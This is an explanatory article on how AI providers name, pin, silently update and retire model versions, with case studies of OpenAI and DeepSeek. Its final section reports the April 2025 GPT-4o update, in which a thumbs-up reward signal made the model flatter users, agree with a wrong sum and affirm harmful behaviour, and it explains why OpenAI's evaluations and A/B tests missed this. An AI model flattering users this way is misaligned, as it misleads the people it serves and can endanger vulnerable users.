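# Overlapping AI model versions: pinned snapshots, silent updates and rollbacks

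## Model versions and what would count as a generation

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, using billions of learned numbers called weights. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run these models and offer them mainly through chatbots such as ChatGPT and through APIs, interfaces that let other companies' software send requests and receive answers. In both cases, a single product name usually covers several versions of the model, made at different times and often in use during the same weeks or years. People speak of model "generations", such as GPT-4 and GPT-5, as though each one replaced the last. Whether it does depends on how companies make, name and withdraw versions.

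### From one base model to many versions

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model continues text well but does not yet behave like an assistant, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI does this. The company first fine-tunes the base model on a broad set of ideal responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers save the weights at many points during training. Each saved set is a checkpoint, a file that anyone who holds it can copy exactly.

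Commercial developers keep most of their checkpoints private, so an open model shows the process better. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published every stage of a model family built at the Allen Institute for AI. The smaller base model, with 7 billion weights, was pre-trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (text fragments), then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material and 50 billion more to extend the length of text it could handle. Three lines were built from that base: Think, which reasons at length before answering; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, which skips supervised fine-tuning and starts with reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study that followed the model through its training, lists three checkpoints each for Think and Instruct: one after supervised fine-tuning, one after direct preference optimization (training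 on pairs of better and worse answers), and the final model. RL-Zero has five variants, for mathematics, code, instruction following, general use and a mix. The smaller base therefore has eleven published descendants, not counting the later 3.1 releases.

The question of which version descends from which can have more than one answer. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which measured the energy that went into the same family, Instruct and Think share a first round of fine-tuning on reasoning, because that round also improved Instruct's results in mathematics and code. For the larger, 32-billion-weight model, Ettinger and colleagues ran the middle stage of training twice in parallel and merged the results. OpenAI similarly tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one updated model. By May 2025, a year after GPT-4o arrived in ChatGPT, the company had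 released five major updates to the model, each with new post-training.

A busy service needs many servers, so the company copies its chosen checkpoint across them. It runs each copy with a serving configuration, meaning everything besides the weights that shapes an answer. This includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words), safety filters, limits on how long the model may reason, and the underlying software and hardware. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of what nine model developers and seven hosting companies disclose, also counts search components, tool access and the policies that route requests as part of the configuration.

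Numerical precision belongs here too, although Abraham and Bucknall class it with changes to the model. Rounding the weights to fewer digits makes a model cheaper to run and can alter its answers. The hosting company Together AI serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a compact format called MXFP4. Groq, another host, serves the same weights but does not disclose the precision. A customer who tries both hosts is using the same checkpoint, possibly at different precisions.

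### Snapshots, aliases and the rest, with an invented product

A snapshot is a checkpoint offered to customers under a fixed version name. Suppose a company sells an assistant called Larch. In March 2026 it offers one checkpoint as larch-2026-03-10, and in June it offers a better one as larch-2026-06-02. A customer whose software calls the March name has pinned the March version, and the June release does not change it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for a model OpenAI released in September 2026, describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version of the model" so that performance and behaviour stay consistent.

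The company also accepts requests for larch-latest, an alias that the provider can move from one snapshot to another. In spring it points to the March version, and some time after the June release the company moves it to the new one. Customers who call the alias then get a different model without changing their code. In 2025 Anthropic told customers that it usually moved its aliases within a week of a new snapshot, so the "latest" name could still point to the older model for some days.

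Larch is available from its maker and from a cloud company that rents out the same snapshots. It therefore has two endpoints, where an endpoint is an address at which one provider serves one named model. (OpenAI's documentation instead uses the word for a route within its API, such as the one for batch jobs.) The distinction matters because the same model can behave differently at two endpoints. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default to OpenAI's GPT-5 models, and that OpenAI's own API does not.

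In July the company rewrites Larch's system prompt to make answers shorter, and tells nobody. This is a silent update, which Abraham and Bucknall's working definition describes as a change in behaviour or system "without disclosure linking the change to a specific named version and effective date". A silent update need not change the weights. Not every change under an old name is silent. OpenAI's *Changelog* entry for 25 September 2026 describes a bug in image encoding that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, then three days old, worse at understanding images. OpenAI fixed the bug without renaming either model, but the entry gives the date and both names and advises customers who use images to rerun their evaluations, so the fix was not silent.

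By August, users are complaining that the June version flatters them, and the company points larch-latest back to the March snapshot. This is a rollback, the return of a service to an earlier version or configuration. In a real case in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o over about 24 hours. Such a rollback is possible because the older checkpoint still exists as a file, unchanged since it was last used.

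### Annual plants and the Moran model

Biologists distinguish populations by whether their generations overlap. Annual plants set seed and die before the next year's plants grow. Humans and most other mammals live alongside their offspring. Population genetics has a standard model for each case.

The Wright-Fisher model describes generations that do not overlap. Every member of the new generation is a copy of a randomly chosen member of the old one, and then the old generation is gone. If a population has N members and a share p of them are red, the chance that the next generation contains exactly k red members is

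N! / (k! (N − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

With two red plants and two white ones, the chance that all four successors are the same colour is 2 in 16, so one colour can disappear in a single generation.

In the Moran model, one individual reproduces and one dies at each step, both picked at random. With the same four plants, there is a 1 in 4 chance that the reds rise to three, a 1 in 4 chance that they fall to one, and a 1 in 2 chance that nothing changes, so neither colour can vanish in one step. In a population of N, it takes N steps to complete what the Wright-Fisher model treats as one generation, and old and new members coexist throughout.

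For Larch, the Wright-Fisher case corresponds to a company stopping the service at midnight and restarting every server with the June checkpoint. The Moran case corresponds to swapping servers one by one, so that for a day or two a request may reach either version. The comparison covers little beyond timing. Both biological models pick at random, while a company picks on purpose and can bring back a retired version, which is impossible with a dead plant.

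Starting points give a separate reason to expect likeness within a generation. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, explain that a body grown from one cell consists of clones, apart from mutations that arise as its cells divide. Starting again from a single cell also keeps those differences from building up, because a mutant cell that founds a new body passes its mutation to every cell there, so the new body is uniform again. In animals that reproduce by splitting off large pieces, a mixture of genetically different cells can persist across generations. The cells of a plant grown from seed are alike because the plant also begins as one cell, a fertilised egg.

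Each server in a fleet loads the same checkpoint file, so the copies of the model begin with identical weights, much as the cells of one plant begin with the same genes. A fault on one machine does not pass to the next. The plants in a field grew from different seeds and usually differ genetically, so if Larch ever formed a perfectly clean generation, it would be more uniform than any ordinary field of annuals.

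### Four questions inside "clean generations"

The claim that deployed models come in clean generations combines several claims, any of which can be false while the others are true.

1. Does each answer come from exactly one checkpoint?
2. Does the old version leave before the new one arrives?
3. Does one name mean one version?
4. Does a fixed version behave the same over time?

The question about checkpoints applies to a single answer, not the whole service. A merged model passes because one set of weights produces the answer, even though several training runs went into it. A service with a router, software that decides which model handles a given request, also passes if the router sends the whole request to one model. Products that divide the work between models are harder to classify. According to OpenAI, its voice model GPT-Live-1 can keep a conversation going while "a backend model or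 agent handles reasoning and tools". One model produces the voice and another does some of the reasoning, so the spoken answer doesn't come from a single checkpoint.

Older AI models can remain in service after their successors arrive. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Models* page had more than ninety entries and listed GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 alongside GPT-5.6. Some entries are aliases and one, GPT-4.5 Preview, is labelled "deprecated", so the count overstates how many separate models a customer could call, but the overlap is still clear. A model can also remain available elsewhere after its developer stops serving it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed the model until 10 September, 143 days later. Overlap can also begin before a release, because OpenAI tries candidate models on a small number of ChatGPT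 users while everyone else stays on the current version.

Model names are confusing partly because a name without a date may or may not be fixed to one version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes two naming systems that look alike. The name claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias that points to the most recent dated snapshot of that model. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 also has no date, but it refers to a single snapshot, and Anthropic promises never to point it to another. Only two of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied publish a central list showing which version each alias currently points to. Giving one version several names does less harm. Claude Opus 5, for example, has a slightly longer name on Bedrock than on Anthropic's API, but both names refer to the same model.

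Whether a fixed version behaves the same is the least settled of the four, because the companies promise slightly different things. OpenAI mentions consistent performance and behaviour in its description of a snapshot. Anthropic guarantees fixed weights, but says the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change and occasionally produce minor differences. The same page says Anthropic does not update the "configuration" of an existing model name, which can only be true if "configuration" excludes some of the things that affect an answer. Anthropic's promise is more cautious and probably more realistic, since a company has to repair its servers and filters while customers are using them.

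Models usually choose each fragment of text partly at random, so one unchanged version can give two different answers to the same question within a minute. Two different replies are therefore no evidence of an update. Testing whether a model still behaves the same means comparing patterns over many replies, such as how often it gets a sum right or refuses a request.

If Larch's customers pin the March and June snapshots side by side, each snapshot name refers to one version and the generations overlap. If the company instead replaces the March version with the June version for everyone at midnight and keeps calling the product "Larch", the generations do not overlap, and the name has referred to two versions.

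### Counting versions by their share of traffic

Overlap comes in degrees. A service that sends one request in a thousand to an old version has overlapping generations, and so does a service that splits its traffic down the middle, but a user would hardly notice the first. Population geneticists meet the same difficulty when they count variants of a gene, some common and some very rare. One of their answers is an effective number, and it carries over to model versions directly:

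effective number of versions = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is the share of requests that one version answers. The sum of squares is the chance that two requests picked at random went to the same version. *Genetic Characterization of the Arabian Horse Population in Tunisia Using Microsatellites* applies the same formula to gene variants in horses, and political scientists use it to count parties of unequal size.

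Suppose the June version of Larch answers 70 percent of requests, the March version 20 percent, and a test candidate 10 percent. The squares of these shares are 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.54, and 1 divided by 0.54 is about 1.85. Three versions are in service, but traffic is about as concentrated as if slightly fewer than two versions shared it equally. Three equal shares would give exactly 3, and shares of 98, 1 and 1 percent would give about 1.04.

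The formula is one of the Hill numbers, which differ in how heavily they weight the common types. The Hill number of order 0 is a plain count of types. *Population Size in Evolutionary Biology Is More Than the Effective Size* explains that this count ignores how common each type is, while higher orders are increasingly sensitive to unevenness. For the invented Larch shares, order 0 gives 3, order 1 gives about 2.23, and order 2, the formula above, gives 1.85. *Allele Frequency Spectra as a General Tool for Modeling Genetic Diversity* identifies order 2 as the one most often used for gene variants. Rare versions barely affect the order 2 result, so someone who wants to know whether anybody still receives the old model should use the plain count.

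The effective number also depends on the period over which shares are measured. If Larch switches every server at noon, with equal traffic before and after, the shares for the whole day are 50% each and the effective number is 2, although the two versions never ran together. Measured minute by minute, the effective number is 1 all day. During a gradual rollout, the minute-by-minute figure rises from 1 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. The formula also doesn't account for how different the versions are, so two checkpoints a week apart count as much as two models built years apart.

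Companies do not normally publish these shares. Of the seven developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample that run both a chatbot and an API, none discloses which dated snapshot is behind the chatbot, and no provider's API responses show how a request was routed. An outsider therefore cannot work out the shares from the labels on collected answers. Companies occasionally release partial information. On 2 May 2025, after the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o traffic in ChatGPT was using the previous version, which means that version's share was about 100 percent that day. It gave no shares for the days of the rollout or the rollback, when the effective number would have been above 1.

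## Fixed and moving version names at OpenAI and DeepSeek

Companies publish which version names customers can call and when those names stop working, but not what share of traffic each version gets. The published records show which versions were available at the same time and how often a provider has put a new model behind an old name.

### From a dated name to a shutdown

OpenAI released GPT-5 to API customers on 7 August 2025 as the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07. As usual, it gave the next version, GPT-5.1, a separate name, gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, when it came out in November 2025, so software pinned to the August snapshot kept using that snapshot.

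OpenAI classifies the models on its API as active, deprecated or shutdown. An active model has no announced retirement. A deprecated model has a shutdown date but still works until then. After shutdown, the standard API no longer accepts requests for the model. The company emails affected customers, posts the date in its documentation and puts it in a data field that customers' software can check. OpenAI deprecated GPT-5 on 11 June 2026, with a shutdown date of 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the model's release.

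How much notice OpenAI gives before retiring a model depends on the type of model. It promises at least six months for generally available models and at least three for image models and specialised variants, such as those adapted for programming. Preview models, which have "preview" in their names, may get much less; OpenAI's example is two weeks. They have often had longer. GPT-4.5 Preview got three months in 2025, according to the August 2026 edition of *Deprecations*, OpenAI's record of retirements. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons.

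By November 2026 the retirements that OpenAI had scheduled included these:

| Snapshot | Notice | Shutdown | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| gpt-image-2-2026-04-21 | 10 November 2026 | 10 February 2027 | 3 months |
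| gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 6 months |

The three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 don't fit the policy. Neither is a preview or an obvious specialised variant, and the six-month rule was already in the August edition. OpenAI gives no reason in its list. It may have used the safety and compliance exception without announcing it, or missed its own minimum. Either way, a customer who had planned around the published policy lost half the expected time.

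In August the three-month minimum covered only specialised variants, but by November it also covered image models. OpenAI gave gpt-image-1.5 six months' notice in June, but gave only three to gpt-image-2, which will have been available for less than ten months when it shuts down.

OpenAI does not always retire models in order of age. The August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o is due to shut down 34 days after GPT-5, which came out a year later. GPT-4.5 Preview, released in February 2025, had a shutdown date of 14 July 2025, while a GPT-4 snapshot from 2023 was scheduled to run until 23 October 2026. The models available on a given day can therefore include older and newer ones but not some released in between.

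Customers have found the notices hard to understand, partly because of aliases. In *Clarification needed*, a June 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer who used gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 to classify large volumes of text asked whether the short name gpt-5-mini would keep working after the snapshot was shut down. If so, the customer might have been able to simply switch to the short name. Another user answered that the short name only points to the dated model. OpenAI's August record listed just the dated name, but its November list gives both names the same shutdown date. OpenAI could have pointed the alias to a newer model but chose to let it lapse.

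The same customer worried about the price of the recommended replacement, then GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI had changed its recommendation to GPT-5.6 Terra by August and to GPT-6.1 Terra by November, while the old snapshot remained unchanged throughout its notice period.

### GPT-4o beside GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. Since gpt-4o-2024-08-06 remains callable until 14 January 2027, both models are available through the API for 58 days. OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the overlap concerns API customers.

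Several models of intermediate age were available on the same day. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were deprecated but still working, and OpenAI was also selling GPT-5.6 Sol at a promotional price until at least 21 November. A plain count of versions is therefore high, but an effective number could be much lower if most customers had moved on. OpenAI mentioned "declining usage" when it announced an earlier batch of retirements in September 2025, but it gave no figures.

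Even the newest family does not share one version number. OpenAI sells GPT-6 in four lines: Astra is the most capable, Sol balances ability and cost, Terra is fast and good with images, and Luna is the cheapest. The company released them to API customers on these dates in 2026:

| Line | GPT-6 | GPT-6.1 | GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 3 September | none | 17 November |
| Sol | 22 September | 29 September | 17 November |
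| Terra | none | 26 October | none |
| Luna | 22 September | none | none |

When OpenAI released GPT-6.2, the newest versions of the family's lines had three different version numbers: 6.2 Astra, 6.2 Sol, 6.1 Terra and 6 Luna. OpenAI listed these models that day for a new discount for customers willing to wait up to two or eight hours for an answer. *Using GPT-6*, an OpenAI customer guide from before the November release, also mixes version numbers, with 6 Astra, 6.1 Sol, 6.1 Terra and 6 Luna.

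A number such as 6.1 mainly shows a model's place in its own line. GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol as the recommended version after only a week, while Luna was still at 6 in late November. OpenAI also kept using older versions after 6.2 arrived. On 24 November it released special configurations for clinical questions, built on the two 6.2 models and on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which it had superseded a week earlier.

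### When a name has no date

The name gpt-6.2-astra contains no date, so it could be either a snapshot or an alias. The documentation for closely related models suggests it is a snapshot. OpenAI lists gpt-6-astra as the default snapshot of GPT-6 Astra and gives no other name for that model. *GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI's reference page for an earlier model, likewise lists gpt-5.6-sol as the default snapshot, with gpt-5.6 as an alias that sends requests to it.

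The naming seems to have changed with GPT-5.6. In July 2026, a customer posting in *Deprecation notice*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, listed the chat models that would remain after all the announced shutdowns. In that list, the main models up to GPT-5.5 have dated names, most with a short alias as well, while the three GPT-5.6 models have no dated names. Since gpt-6.2-astra has the same form as the GPT-5.6 names, and OpenAI's changelog gives no dated name for it, it is very probably a fixed snapshot.

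Some doubt remains because OpenAI has moved undated names before. On 15 December 2025, the company released new dated snapshots of four small audio models. It kept the short names, such as gpt-realtime-mini, on the older snapshots until 13 January 2026, then moved them to the new ones and told customers which dated names to use if they wanted the previous versions. Unlike those models, GPT-6 Astra has no dated snapshots, so OpenAI would have to create one before it could move that name and still let customers use the previous version.

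An alias does not always point to the newest snapshot. According to the July list in *Deprecation notice*, gpt-4o pointed to the August 2024 snapshot even though OpenAI had released a newer one in November of that year. Customers who wanted the November snapshot had to request it by its full name.

A snapshot name also fixes less than it may seem to. OpenAI's August record defined "legacy" models as those that no longer receive updates, which implies that other models do receive some. The company has repaired image handling in GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna without changing their names. The safest assumption is that gpt-6.2-astra will keep pointing to the same release, though OpenAI may still repair the system that serves it.

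Anthropic has also switched from movable undated names to fixed ones, a change that Abraham and Bucknall date to the Claude 4.6 generation. They say names from that generation are immutable, but in one passage they use claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias.

Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, has a stricter system. It identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the files, which changes if anyone alters them. Older versions stay callable by their codes, so a customer who has noted one can check later that the files are the same. Customers who use a dated name at OpenAI or an undated one at Anthropic have to trust the provider not to change the files.

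### One name, six models: chat-latest

OpenAI promises that the model behind the name chat-latest will change. The company introduced the name on 5 May 2026 and described the model behind it as one used in ChatGPT, for API customers who wanted to try the latest improvements. It announced new versions on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November. The gaps ranged from 23 to 62 days and averaged about six weeks.

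On 28 May, the same day as the change, OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast model that ChatGPT used for everyday answers, according to its release notes. The changelog entries for May and June link chat-latest to the "Instant" model or to ChatGPT's chat improvements. The August entry instead defines chat-latest as the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers, and the October entry adds the Business and Enterprise plans.

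That looks like a change in the kind of model behind the name, though the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's catalogue still described chat-latest as the latest Instant model after the August update. (The catalogue includes GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 7 August, so it dates from then or later.) Either the catalogue was out of date or the new wording described much the same model. The changelog entries from August onward do not give the version, so an API customer could not tell from them which was true.

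OpenAI adds to the confusion by calling chat-latest a "snapshot" in its changelog. The name is an alias in the usual sense, because OpenAI writes in the same entry that it will regularly update the "underlying model snapshot".

OpenAI had offered moving chat names before, but most of them included a version number. It released gpt-5.2-chat-latest in December 2025 and updated it the following February. It released gpt-5.3-chat-latest on 3 March 2026 and updated it thirteen days later. The number presumably limited customers using the 5.3 name to newer versions of GPT-5.3. The name chat-latest has no such limit. By November OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.2 for serious work in the same entries where it had recommended GPT-5.5 in May.

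The numbered names did not last long. When OpenAI retired chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026, it recommended gpt-5.1-chat-latest as the replacement. It shut that name down on 23 July, so customers who had followed the advice had to change their code again after about five months. The 5.2 and 5.3 names had a shutdown date of 10 August. A single name that never expires spares customers this work, but the model behind it changes while their code stays the same.

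Researchers in particular have asked for fixed versions. In *Feature Request*, a forum user asked OpenAI for a dated version of GPT-5's fast chat model "whose behavior won't change out from under published results". The user was willing for the system prompt to remain secret as long as it didn't change. OpenAI's record of the later shutdown lists gpt-5-chat-latest without a dated snapshot, although it lists several other aliases with theirs. A study that used gpt-5-chat-latest can no longer be repeated on the same model through the standard API.

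### Ten releases of deepseek-chat

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that sells access to its models and also publishes their weights, kept a moving name in use for much longer. Abraham and Bucknall followed the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases over nineteen months from May 2024, an average of about two months apart. A program written in May 2024 that always called deepseek-chat would have changed models nine times without any edits to its code.

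DeepSeek originally offered deepseek-chat for conversation and deepseek-coder for programming. When it released DeepSeek V2.5 in 2024, it pointed both names to that model, keeping both so that existing programs would continue to work. Someone who then tested the two names against each other would have been comparing V2.5 with itself. The answers would probably still have differed a little by chance, which a tester could easily have mistaken for a difference between models.

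Counting these names can give the wrong number of versions. Counting deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder as two models on a day when both pointed to V2.5 gives too high a total, while counting deepseek-chat as one model over nineteen months gives a total that is nine too low. Anyone counting versions has to specify a date and find out which model each name pointed to then, which outsiders can do only if the provider publishes that information.

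Abraham and Bucknall describe deepseek-chat as still available in 2026. But the releases they documented run only to about the end of 2025, so they do not show which model deepseek-chat pointed to a year later, or whether deepseek-coder still worked. Since 24 November 2026, chat-latest has pointed to the latest ChatGPT model for paying subscribers.

On Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI models, an auto-updated alias for a Gemini model "always points to the latest stable model". Customers who use the alias should therefore not receive previews, but their model still changes whenever Google declares a new version stable.

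Groq, a company that hosts Meta's open-weight Llama models, automatically redirects requests that use some older Llama names to newer variants, according to Abraham and Bucknall. A program can therefore keep running after Groq retires the model it used. OpenAI's API instead rejects requests for a retired model, which breaks the program but lets the customer know that something has changed.

### Versions that outlast their retirement

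A retirement date applies to one company's service, so Claude 3 Haiku stayed listed on Amazon's Bedrock for 143 days after Anthropic retired it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Cohere, a Canadian developer, retired command-r-03-2024 on 15 September 2025, but Bedrock kept serving it until 19 August 2026, 338 days later. They found no public notice that reconciled the two dates.

Bedrock also carries OpenAI models. On 1 June 2026 OpenAI announced that customers could call GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 there through a version of its Responses API. Amazon has since added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under the name openai.gpt-6-astra, through two endpoints, one of which is available only in Oregon. If Amazon sets its own retirement dates for these models, as it did for Claude 3 Haiku, some of them could remain available on Bedrock after OpenAI stops serving them.

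OpenAI's definition of shutdown mentions only the standard API, and the company invites customers who need a retired model to ask its sales team about dedicated capacity, which means computers reserved for one customer. OpenAI may therefore still run some retired versions for a few large customers without the public knowing.

Models that customers have fine-tuned, or trained further, can also have their own shutdown dates. OpenAI's August record gave the old base model babbage-002 a shutdown date of 28 September 2026, and gave customers' fine-tuned versions of it until 23 October. Fine-tuned versions of the models on OpenAI's November list, such as GPT-4o, stop working when the base model does. One customer in *Deprecation notice* objected that people had spent a great deal of time adjusting such models to their needs, and that work does not transfer to a replacement.

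A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer control when the model is retired. When DeepSeek moves deepseek-chat to a new model, it changes what its own servers run, but not the copies of earlier weights that other people have downloaded. Anyone who has a copy can share it, or run it on suitable hardware without authorization from DeepSeek's servers. The company could take down its download page or change the licence for future releases, but neither step would delete the copies people already have.

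OpenAI is in the same position with its open-weight models. Its catalogue describes gpt-oss-120b as small enough to fit on a single H100, a processor common in data centres, so many organisations could keep running it for as long as they liked. They cannot do this with GPT-4o, because its weights are on computers that OpenAI or its partners control.

Although published weights can be kept permanently, an old open model drops out of use if nobody pays to run it. The weights also don't include the serving configuration. Someone who runs DeepSeek V2.5 at home has the model that deepseek-chat once pointed to, but perhaps not the same system prompt, filters or numerical precision, so the answers may differ slightly. Anyone can also train published weights further, so altered versions circulate alongside the original, sometimes under similar names.

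### What customers and providers get from each

A pinned name lets customers keep using an older version when an update does not suit them. OpenAI promised better reliability and voice quality when it updated its small audio models in December 2025. Some customers in *Deprecation notice* complained that the new version of the text-to-speech model, gpt-4o-mini-tts, did not follow instructions properly, and that they still needed the version from March 2025. When OpenAI moved the short name to the new version in January, those customers could go back to the March version by using its dated name. The complaints come from a handful of forum users, so they do not show that the update was worse overall.

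Even that remedy was uncertain. Users in the thread noticed that the March snapshot disappeared from OpenAI's list of coming retirements and then came back. OpenAI's August record lists it among the models that shut down on 23 July 2026, but the November list shows it as deprecated, with a shutdown date of 6 January 2027. OpenAI may have postponed the shutdown, or one of the records may be wrong. A customer who depended on the snapshot had reason to test whether the name still worked instead of relying on the documentation.

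Moving names suit customers who prefer improvements to stability. Someone building a casual chat feature may be happy to get the model that ChatGPT subscribers have, without following release announcements or editing code every few months. If a provider finds a serious flaw in a model, it can also move everyone who uses the moving name to a better one at once. Customers who pinned the flawed version keep it until they switch or the provider shuts it down.

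Providers have reason to limit the number of pinned versions because each one needs some hardware of its own. A server with one model loaded cannot answer for another without loading different weights. If, for example, keeping a version ready takes eight processors, ten rarely used versions occupy eighty processors that could be serving a popular model. OpenAI gave different reasons in April 2026, when it wrote that retiring older models would improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose. Several customers found this unconvincing, and one answered that shutting down models people had relied on for years achieved the opposite. OpenAI did not mention cost in that notice, but cost probably plays a part.

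Pinning also postpones change and makes it larger when it comes. A customer who has stayed on gpt-4o-2024-08-06 has used the same model for more than two years. OpenAI now recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, so that customer would skip GPT-4.1 and the whole GPT-5 series. For this customer the generations are separate, with one model until January and a very different one afterwards. A customer using chat-latest has had five smaller changes since May. Which is easier probably depends on how much testing the customer does, since one large change needs one careful round of tests and frequent small ones need constant checking.

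OpenAI advises customers to use its numbered models for production, meaning software that real users depend on, and to keep chat-latest for trying things out. Before replacing a pinned model, customers are advised to send typical requests to both the old and new versions and compare answers, speed and cost. They can do that only while both versions are running. Customers get no such period with chat-latest, because OpenAI offers no dated name for the model being replaced. A customer who noticed a difference in the answers on 25 November could not call the October model to check.

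## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and its reversal

ChatGPT users can't pin a dated snapshot as API customers can, so when OpenAI updates the chatbot's default model, everyone who relies on the default gets the new version. In April 2025 the default was GPT-4o, and ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the update.

On 25 April OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how such answers affect novices, gives the example of a model accepting that 18 − 12 = 5 because the user believes it. Users posted other examples. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT had called a joke business idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025) describes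 a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and got the affirmations they requested to celebrate hunger pangs. People shared these answers because they were bad, so they don't show how often the model behaved this way, but OpenAI did not dispute the problem. It withdrew the update the following week and on 2 May published a long account of how it had made the update and why its checks had failed.

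### A reward for thumbs-up

OpenAI trained the update in its usual way, first on ideal answers that humans or existing models had written and then by reinforcement learning. The sycophancy probably came from the reinforcement learning, where several reward signals score the model's answers. According to OpenAI, the criteria include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, and changing the weights changes what the model learns, even if the base model and the prompts stay the same.

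For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This data is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that its changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

The company did not publish its formula, but a weighted average with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on the thumbs signal, because some users dislike bad news. A flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are

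frank answer = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.3 × w

flattering answer = 0.5 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

The totals are equal when w is one third. When w is 0.2, the frank answer has the higher total, 0.70 to 0.58. When w is 0.4, the flattering answer has the higher total, 0.66 to 0.60, although the frank one still has the higher primary score.

The same arithmetic shows why testing changes one at a time can miss a problem. The April candidates included better use of feedback, changes to memory (the facts that ChatGPT keeps about a user between conversations) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thought each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. In the invented example, suppose two adjustments each raise w by 0.1 from a starting point of 0.2. With either one alone, w is 0.3 and the frank answer stays ahead, 0.65 to 0.62, but with both, w is 0.4 and the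 flattering answer moves ahead.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. It gave no weights and no results from retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives much the same diagnosis, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That diagnosis came from OpenAI's own teams, so it is not independent confirmation, but it fits earlier research. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a 2022 study in which Anthropic found that reinforcement learning from human feedback does not train sycophancy away and may encourage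 it.

### What each check missed

OpenAI's engineers made many candidates for the April update, each with a slightly different recipe, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The handful that scored best for intelligence and safety went on to tests with users. Staff came to call the winning version HH. OpenAI had four kinds of checks that might have caught HH's sycophancy before launch.

Offline evaluations test a model on prepared questions, without involving users, in areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. HH generally did well on them, including on behaviour, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch tested for sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The company had reason to test for sycophancy, since its own Model Spec discouraged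 it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could stop a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also checked answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. A model can pass both and still tell an ordinary user that a bad plan is brilliant. OpenAI also measured hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but more to track progress than to block releases. It reserved its heavier tests, which covered dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, for frontier models and risky new products, and it expected the April update to be fairly subtle.

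OpenAI then ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI counted this in HH's favour, but one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of data it had used as a reward in training. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery will do well on a test of approval, so the result was more a repeat of the training signal than an independent check. Choosing the most popular of several candidates may have made the problem worse, because a more flattering candidate was more likely to win.

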